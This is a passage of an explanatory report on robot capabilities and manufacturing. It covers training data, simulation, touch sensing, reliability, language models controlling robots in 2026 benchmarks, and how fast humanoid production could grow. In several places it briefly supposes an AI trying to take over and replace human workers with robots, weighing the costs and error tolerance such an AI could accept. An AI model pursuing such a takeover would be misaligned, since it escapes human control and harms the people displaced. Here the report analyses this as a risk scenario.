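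Filming people is cheaper. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, using cleaners who wore cameras under their cap brims, so that it could sell the recordings to robotics companies. YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people using their hands. But recovering the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from a flat picture is very hard, and Goldberg does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Some companies try to get around this by paying people to do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like robots and record much more than a camera can.

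Goldberg would rather put robots to work on narrow jobs and save the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of recordings in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year collection, but less varied. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that robots face a "chicken-and-egg problem", because they have to be useful before they can collect data on the job, and they need data to become useful. If a company solves this problem, every robot it sells supplies more data, so the gap could start to close quickly after years of slow progress.

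### Practising in simulation

A virtual robot can practise much faster than a real one and does no damage when it fails, so companies use simulation to teach humanoids to walk. Figure, a humanoid maker, had a virtual copy of its robot attempt to walk millions of times while software scored the results. This fit years of practice into a few hours, and the physical robot could then walk too. Skild gave a model the equivalent of 1,000 years of practice in simulation. The model could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

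Handling objects is hard to learn by trial and error, partly because a beginner succeeds so rarely. A robot that moves at random might swing its arm millions of times without driving in a nail, so the training never has a success to reward. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, researchers got around this by awarding points for intermediate steps such as picking up the hammer. The virtual robot needed 50 hours of training and ended up with an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and learned a better technique.

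Simulators also get the physics of contact wrong. Goldberg explains that when a gripper holds an object, the places where they touch keep changing, both materials deform slightly, and the friction depends on microscopic details of their surfaces. Nobody can measure all this accurately enough to simulate it. An error of less than a millimetre can make a real robot drop a glass of water, even if the simulation looks realistic on screen.

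The best evidence against this pessimism is *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, in which researchers trained models using no real robot data. The models learned from 1.7 million demonstrations, produced by scripted motion planners in simulated rooms, rather than by trial and error. The researchers varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions widely so that the models would not depend on any one simulated world being accurate. Their main model picked up real objects and put them in the right place in 79.2% of trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model trained on thousands of hours of real recordings. Another model, with the same design as the still older π0 but trained on the simulated data, did much better than π0, which suggests that the data made the difference.

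The robot was less successful at opening real doors. It grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, partly because of hardware faults. The researchers also left out tasks like inserting a peg in a hole or handling cloth, rope and food, because they did not think simulators were good enough. Simulation therefore works for more kinds of handling than Goldberg allowed, but the tasks it still leaves out mostly involve objects that bend or fit tightly together, as one would expect from Goldberg's explanation.

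### The argument from touch

Roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that more data of the usual kind would not solve the problem. His companies have produced the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text. But people already had good ways to record and transmit all three. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out decades earlier which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

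People depend on touch when they use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and muscles also sense force. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

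A video of somebody's hands contains none of this information, and a person steering a robot usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and calls the idea of humanoids replacing manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Both sides have commercial interests. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to defend them to investors who prefer humanoids, and many of the optimists are selling humanoids.

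One reply is that a robot does not have to sense things the way a person does. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate between Cotra and Lee, compared robot hands to self-driving cars. The cars' cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand could similarly combine a crude pressure sensor with infrared.

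π0.7 is more direct evidence. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch, yet it can peel vegetables and work an espresso machine using grippers. Cameras mounted near the gripper can show an object starting to slip, which a person would feel instead. Even the match experiment is less one-sided than it first appears, because the woman did light the match, although she still had feeling in the rest of her hand. Losing touch in her fingertips mainly cost her time, and a robot that works slowly all day and night could still be useful.

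These successes do not refute Brooks entirely, because people tend to train robots on tasks that suit the robots. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, where the robot can also see whether it has a good grip. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Researchers are also starting to record touch. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand, and a computer records both the robot hand's movements and the readings from its touch sensors.

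### The last few errors

A robot can do impressive things in a video and still be useless as a worker, because small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job. If failures are independent of one another, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a job with 100 steps:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole job |
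|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A robot that gets 99% of steps right would have to fail about 100 times less often at each step to complete a 100-step job 99% of the time. The best model in *MolmoB0T* had a 79.2% success rate on pick-and-place moves, so it would manage three in a row only about half the time.

The calculation underestimates a robot that can notice a mistake and try again. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the robot gets one retry with the same odds, only one step in 10,000 fails, and the whole job succeeds 99% of the time. This is one reason to train on failures. *MolmoB0T* deliberately included failed attempts followed by retries in its training data, and gave the retries three times the usual weight. But retrying does not help when a mistake cannot be undone, such as dropping a glass that shatters.

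Rare errors are also slow to find. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At the pace Google recorded demonstrations for RT-2, 13 robots would take nearly four months to make that many attempts. If the engineers then changed the model, they might have to start again. For many software tasks, a company could run the same test on thousands of computers in an afternoon.

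Self-driving cars show how long this can take. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a Google project, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. In the debate with Cotra, Lee said that Waymo's software had been handling 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. By 2025 its taxis were operating in several American cities, but according to Goldberg they still relied on remote human operators when a car met something unfamiliar. Narayanan says self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, so the remaining errors did eventually prove fixable.

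Other robots may take less time to develop than self-driving cars did. A car that makes a mistake can kill someone, so Waymo had to be extremely reliable before it could sell anything, while a warehouse can tolerate occasional mistakes. Goldberg says that Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out when they do. Waymo also did much of its work before vision-language models existed. On the other hand, general-purpose robots may be harder to build because they have to touch almost everything they work on, while a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without hitting anything.

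How reliable a robot has to be also depends on whether people are around to help. Ambi's machines are useful because someone can deal with the dropped packages. An AI trying to replace its human workforce could tolerate a lot of minor damage, such as broken dishes, but it would need robots that could fix their own mistakes, including mistakes that stop other robots from working.

### Weak brains or weak bodies

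Roboticists disagree about whether a typical humanoid robot is held back mainly by its software or its hardware. Cotra leans towards software. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also blame an "intelligence bottleneck", though they might be expected to take this view because their company builds robot models. Brooks puts more of the blame on hands that cannot feel. Lee agrees that robot hands are far behind human ones, and adds that a robot's body also has to be cheap, efficient and easy to repair.

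Remote steering offers a rough way to tell whether a robot's body or its software is the main obstacle to a given task. If a skilled person can do the task by steering the robot, its body is good enough but its software is not. People can fold laundry and load an air fryer this way, so software is the main obstacle to those tasks. If nobody can do the task through the robot, the body is more likely to be the obstacle. This is less certain, because an operator is controlling an unfamiliar body with little or no sense of touch, whereas an AI could read all of the robot's sensors directly and practise for the equivalent of years.

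If software is the main problem, progress could be as abrupt as it was in image recognition, since an update could fix robots that had worked poorly. The delay would then depend mostly on how many robots existed and how quickly factories could make more.

If bodies are the main problem, several slow steps have to happen one after another. Engineers would have to develop better sensors and fingers that survive years of use, collect touch data with them, train models on the data, and then replace the robots already in service. A more intelligent AI could shorten the design work, but somebody would still have to build each new hand and use it until it broke. As a shortcut, Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs, but replacing all those machines would also take a lot of physical work.

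## How well AI controls robots at the end of 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that proved surprisingly good at controlling robots. Until then, the best controllers had been dedicated vision-language-action models. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was strikingly good. Other people had Astra slice cucumbers, solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and drive a car around a parking lot.

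Demonstrations like these are weak evidence, because people tend to share the attempts that work. Between September and November, several groups ran more systematic tests. They found that the models had become markedly more skilled, but that even the best ones nearly always fail at some ordinary chores.

### Language models as robot controllers

Language models had helped control robots before, mostly as planners. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used one to break a job like cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and left the movements to other software. Some researchers got language models to write robot programs instead, but according to *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), those models were too bad at judging where things were. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest models still struggled to make a four-legged robot move a beach ball precisely.

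Astra and its rivals can work out the movements themselves. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four of them through a program called Agent2Act. The model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the distances to objects, then chooses where the gripper should go next. The program checks the command, converts it into joint movements, and sends the model a measurement of how far the robot ended up from its target. The model then uses new images to choose again. In other tests, the model is a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs to move the robot and can save the ones that work.

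*对决RoboColiseum！*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), describes tests in which researchers removed parts of this loop. With everything in place, Astra succeeded at 90% of ten tasks and made an average of 16.7 decisions per task. Without the report on how far each movement had missed, it succeeded at 80% and needed 35.6 decisions. With only ten tasks, the drop in success could easily be chance, but the increase in decisions is less likely to be. Without a record of its own earlier actions, Astra sometimes picked up a block and then repeated the same failed attempt to put it down. It completed two of four block-placing layouts without the record and all four with it.

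A vision-language-action model can react quickly, but *MotorMind* (2026) points out that it usually needs new demonstrations and more training for a new kind of task or robot. A general model can attempt a new task without demonstrations, using its existing knowledge of objects and space. It may also find its own workarounds, as when agents in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* used the camera on a robot's other arm to see more of the scene. These agents keep the file and web access they have for office work, so one system can act through a computer and a robot at the same time.

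Astra controls robots slowly, because it has to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, according to Williams. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so it needs a network connection. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. Astra picked out and handled the right object in 90% of attempts, at a cost of about $5 each, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in just 25% of attempts, even on an easier version of the test. It did much better when it could look at the scene and decide on the movement itself, which earlier systems had not let language models do.

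### A humanoid doing chores

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, had language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes its second test, which used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from homes and light industry, and included playing the winning move in a chess puzzle, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart.

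Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could write notes and programs for itself. Artificial Analysis then deleted everything except those files and gave the model ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The model could use what it had learned in practice only if it had saved it in those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, in 41. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking into packages, and most could usually play a whole melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

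GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded every time on the piano, abacus, cart and walking tasks, which account for 40 of its successes, but only 21 times out of 60 on the other six. For the piano and abacus, the robot presses or slides parts of an object that stays in place. It has to grip dishes and clothes, carry them and let go in the right place, and clothes also change shape.

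The simulation may partly explain the poor laundry results, since software still simulates cloth badly. Real robots with dedicated models have folded laundry, and Astra has folded a towel on a real robot. The dishwasher result is a more worrying sign for household robots, because a plate is rigid and most of the difficulty is in holding it securely and aiming it at a slot.

### Where dedicated models are still ahead

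RoboColiseum, the test that used Agent2Act, compares general models with dedicated ones on 78 simulated tasks. In October 2026, two dedicated models, Paimon and HiDream-O1-Embodied, had total scores of 77.5 and 76.9 out of 100. Two general models were close behind, Claude Opus 5.5 with 76.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 76.0. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.9 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 66.9.

The totals were close because the two kinds of model had different strengths. Opus, Astra and Sol beat every dedicated model at following instructions and at understanding where things were. The dedicated models did better at general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring, scoring between 63 and 66 while the four general models scored between 39 and 47.

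Astra's failures suggest that it had trouble both knowing how to hold objects and coordinating many fingers at once. It recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and held it steadily only after the researchers told it how to take hold of the handles. It could fit a round block into a hole and pick up a phone charger, but it could not line the plug up with the phone. With a pair of humanlike hands that had 20 finger joints each, it never managed to hold a bowl, even when the researchers supplied the exact positions of the fingers and palms.

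General models also did worse when camera images were poor. When the testers dropped frames, covered part of the lens and added noise, Opus's score for following instructions fell by about 20 points, Astra's by about 32, and Sol's from 95.5 to about 18. This matters in a dusty workshop, but probably not for long, since engineers can add better cameras or train models on poor images.

All of these tasks were simulated. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！*, which reads much like an advertisement, reports the platform's figure of an 89.5% correlation between its results and those of real robots. A high correlation would mean that models that do better in the simulation also tend to do better in reality, but a particular task could still be harder in one than in the other.

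Astra's score also depended heavily on the benchmark. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested it on five, with fewer trials than the official rules require. Astra succeeded at 76% of tasks on RoboTwin 2.0, more than any other method in the comparison, but at 27% and 19% on two harder benchmarks.

Dedicated robotics models have improved. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) described a Google DeepMind model that could control a whole humanoid, and tie knots and seal a plastic bag with five-fingered hands. A smaller version could learn to control a new type of two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A separate reasoning model planned jobs lasting several minutes and tracked their progress. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster.

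Google DeepMind announced the next version on 10 November in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！* (智东西, 2026) lists some of its gains over an earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The company also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the line's speed. If the figure refers to single brackets and the robot handled one a minute, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. That might be acceptable with a worker nearby.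 The result is more useful than most because the robot did a job that a factory needs, on equipment already in use.

### How fast the best controllers are improving

The boldest claims about speed come from Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index. The index works like a chess rating. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B has a rating of R_B, the odds that A will outscore B on the same benchmark are:

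10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A model with a lead of 400 points has odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring the other model, and a lead of about 120 points gives odds of 2 to 1. Playground measures progress against π0, an early Physical Intelligence model rated about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051, about 800 points higher, so its odds of outscoring π0 are roughly 100 to 1.

By Playground's estimate, the leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of all dedicated robot models, which are still improving at the earlier, slower rate.

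The faster trend covers only three months and depends mainly on two releases. Within eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by a total of 281 points, which multiplied the odds by five and made up about three quarters of the gain since August. Progress had been unusually slow from August 2025 to August 2026, when the odds grew by a factor of only 2.4, or one doubling every nine or ten months. Slow progress followed by two big jumps is hard to extrapolate, and Playground has some commercial reason to favour an exciting curve.

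A model could also have 100 to 1 odds of outscoring π0 while completing only slightly more tasks, so those odds do not make a robot 100 times as useful. Playground's figures on task completion are more informative. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress during that year, but the leader's odds on them have risen 21-fold since August. The jump is therefore real on these benchmarks, and it includes precision tasks, where GPT-6 Astra looked weakest in October.

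Results on physical robots are less encouraging. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for both simulated and physical robots. On the hardest tasks with physical robots, the best language model fully completes about one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground's projections imply that a single attempt takes around three minutes and costs around $12, so most of the time and money goes on the roughly nine failed attempts for each success.

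Playground calculates that the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks after another year at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the older pace. The forecast depends almost entirely on which pace continues, and three months of data are not enough to tell.

The cause of the jump is uncertain. Across 21 language models, those that are better at programming mostly have higher robot ratings, as one would expect if they control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above what its programming scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points above. Playground suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun training models specifically for robots, though it has no direct evidence of this. If so, part of the jump may be a one-time gain from starting this training. The training could also be the start of much heavier investment by companies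 with far more computing power than most robotics firms.

### Comparing robots with software

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a measure for software skills that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, and then works out how long a task has to be for a model to succeed half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. If people need time t for a task and a model's horizon is h, the model's chance of success is roughly:

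P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

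The two doubling times are for different quantities, so they don't show that robot skill is growing three times as fast as software skill. METR measures task length by how long the work takes a person, so a model with twice the horizon can take on jobs twice as long. Playground measures the odds of beating one old model, which don't indicate how long a person would need for any task. Those odds would grow in the same way if every model in the index were very bad at its tasks, as long as each was slightly better than the last.

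Somebody could calculate a time horizon for robots by timing people on the same tasks, but the result would be hard to interpret. Programming tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but this connection is much weaker for physical tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed to plug in a phone, which takes a person a few seconds, while a factory robot can repeat one weld all day. A robot's horizon would therefore depend heavily on how much repetition and how many awkward objects the tests involved.

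Even for software, time horizons are an uneven and imprecise measure of AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

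Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete, as inferred from benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

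Given these objections, the headline number overstates AI's lead in software, but the lead remains. Even if 27 hours were 40 times too long, the practical horizon would still be about 40 minutes of skilled work. The hardest RoboDojo tasks take a few minutes per attempt, and the best model fails nine times out of ten.

### How much of the skill gap remains

The new results weaken the argument from data the most. Robot training sets are about 100,000 years of recordings short of those used for chatbots. If robots needed anything close to that much more data, a general language model should not have caught up with dedicated robot models in a few months. A model can evidently learn some of what a robot needs to know from text, images, programming and three-dimensional design. The labs may also have added robot data, but they can hardly have collected enough to close the gap.

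They also tie robot skill more closely to software skill. When robots depended on specially trained models, a breakthrough in chatbots helped them only indirectly. Now each new general model might control robots better on the day of its release. The link is still loose. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, the average ranking on programming benchmarks rose from the 64th percentile to the 84th, while the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Even so, if AI research speeds up greatly, robot skill should follow more closely than the history of robotics suggests.

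Speed is still a weakness, and roboticists disagree about how much it matters. Zeyu Shen of Princeton told Williams that Astra will not "just take over everything", because it is too slow and cannot react to sudden changes. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. In one existing compromise, a smaller robot model proposes movements and Astra reviews and corrects them. Google DeepMind's factory robot similarly uses a reasoning model to follow the job and a faster one to move the arms. Language models can also produce simulations and training data for small, fast models, which would make their own slowness matter much less.

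Cost is currently a larger obstacle than speed. If a worker earned $20 an hour and needed three minutes for a task, the labor would cost $1, compared with $115 for the best language model on RoboDojo's hardest tasks. Fewer failures would close most of that gap, and cheaper models could close the rest. An AI trying to take over might accept costs that no business would, but it would have to find the money and computing power for a very inefficient workforce.

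Delicate handling looks harder to solve. In the autumn of 2026, general models failed at tasks involving plugs, bowls, dishes and laundry, which is close to what one would expect if, as some argue, robots lack a good sense of touch. But dedicated models can already tie knots with artificial fingers, so these failures may not reflect a permanent limit.

The tests provide the least information about long, unattended work. Most involve a single chore in a prepared scene, and somebody resets the room afterwards. Gemini Robotics 2 did jobs lasting several minutes, and the Mercedes-Benz trial took place on a real production line, but how long the trial lasted is unknown. A robot working alone for months would have to cope with worn parts, spills, broken tools and its own earlier mistakes, and success at separate chores is weak evidence of how often it would get stuck.

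## How fast robots can be built

Even if a software update fixed all of these weaknesses overnight, it would only help where there were robots to install it on. At two bytes per parameter, a robot model with five billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under a minute and a half. A thousand robots could download it at the same time. But building a thousand more robots takes motors, gears, batteries, factory space and labour for each one, and the parts have to be made first.

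AI models also need factory-made chips to run on, but the world already has data centres full of chips that can switch from one program to another in minutes. It has no comparable stock of idle robot bodies. Existing robots are mostly things like vacuum cleaners and welding arms, which could not do a plumber's job whatever software they ran.

### Output in 2025 and the arithmetic of doubling

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

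| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The study says the humanoid trend is probably an anomaly. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity because the robots could do little useful work. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese companies have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

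Making 10 million humanoids a year would require 625 times the output of 2025. That is about 9.3 doublings (log₂(625) ≈ 9.3), so the time needed depends heavily on how quickly output doubles.

| Output doubles every | Time from 16,000 to 10 million a year | Date reached, counting from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | early 2030 |
| 9 months | 7.0 years | mid-2032 |
| 12 months | 9.3 years | late 2034 |

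The doubling time is unlikely to stay fixed for that long. Early on, a company can double its output by adding a shift or renting another hall. The last doubling in this example adds five million robots a year, which takes new factories and suppliers.

### What a rush of demand could do

If robots learned to do most manual jobs, buyers would want as many as factories could make, and money would hardly be an obstacle. Denain and Rivière studied earlier cases in which sudden demand sped up production of complicated goods. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War raised demand, and by a factor of 2.8 a year after it did. For American tanks the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32 to 1.91. American and European production of artillery shells was not growing before the war in Ukraine, but grew by a factor of 1.7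 a year after it began.

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. The same increase would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months (the study's own range is five to eight). Output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

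The study's next scenario places such a shock at the end of 2027. It assumes that humanoid output will be doubling only about every nine months by then, which would put it at about 200,000 a year. Three years of faster growth would raise humanoid output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030, and quadruped output to between 15 and 60 million.

Robot production could grow faster or slower than these comparisons suggest. A machine that replaces manual workers would be worth far more than any product on the list, so companies would try harder to remove obstacles. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Even with that power and plenty of public money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. We also can't tell from the historical cases which part or process would limit robot production in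 particular.

### Factories

Building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine with an unlimited budget. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, one of the faster examples, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an old car plant in the United States takes about six to 10 months. Denain and Rivière stress that constructing the building is the easier part, because engineers then have to install precision equipment, check that it works and train people to use it.

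One estimate of the factory space robots would need starts from RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory. It makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, and Agility's target is 10,000. At 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants as big as Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

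The world economy could manage those numbers, but they depend on humanoid factories becoming about as productive as car factories. At RoboFab's current output of at most 500 robots a year, building the same number of robots would take at least 12 times as much factory space.

### The shortage of gears

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, which are sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slower, stronger one, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs one at each major joint, usually 20 to 40.

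The humanoid design in the study uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. World output is about 3 million and 2 million a year respectively. Both supplies give the same ceiling:

3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about 30 times 2025 output. The practical ceiling is lower because the calculation assumes every reducer in the world goes to humanoids, while other industries would keep buying reducers too.

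The limit on production should also rise. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the ultra-clean rooms that chips need, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think that after a sudden surge in demand, output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

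Better hands would worsen the shortage of reducers. The study's design has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has dozens of actuators in each hand. If other companies did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and the robots best suited to delicate work would be the slowest to produce in large numbers. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light industry do not need such hands, and that good software has often made up for simple grippers.

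Export controls could also restrict supply. According to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), China will require export licences for robot joints, large legged robots and robot software from 29 December 2026. The licences could slow factories outside China that depend on Chinese parts, though they would not lower the total number of reducers in the world.

### The range for the end of 2030

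Putting factories and parts together, the study gives these yearly rates for the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock:

| Type of robot | Clearly or probably achievable | Plausible with rapid expansion | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

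The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from the historical comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. That leaves about two years of production at full speed.

All these figures assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out superintelligent AI directing the work, and robots helping to build more robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. The study is therefore much better evidence about how long the first few million capable robots would take than about what would happen after that.

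Epoch's range also assumes that the shock happens. Market forecasters mostly don't assume this, and they expect far fewer robots. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which means output doubling about once a year from 2025. TechNode (2026) reports a similar forecast of 500,000. Both are about a third of the lowest figure in Epoch's range, so the total depends more on whether robots become useful enough to set off a rush than on the exact supply of gears.

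### Who bought humanoids in 2026

Growth in 2026 has been faster than some forecasters expected. In January, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that China would ship 14,000 humanoid robots during the year. It later doubled that to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, the market research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. All of the firms agree that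 output is several times higher than a year earlier.

Counterpoint has since reported shipments of more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total from January to September to more than 38,000 (东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026)). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Counterpoint's figure for 2025, equivalent to doubling every seven months. Growth within 2026 looks a little slower. Shipments averaged 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so the rise to 16,000 corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months, although one quarter is weak evidence.

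Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in the third quarter were equivalent to 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027, slightly more than Epoch's scenario assumes. Growing from 64,000 to 10 million a year would take 7.3 doublings, or about three and a half years if output doubled every six months and more than seven years if it doubled every twelve.

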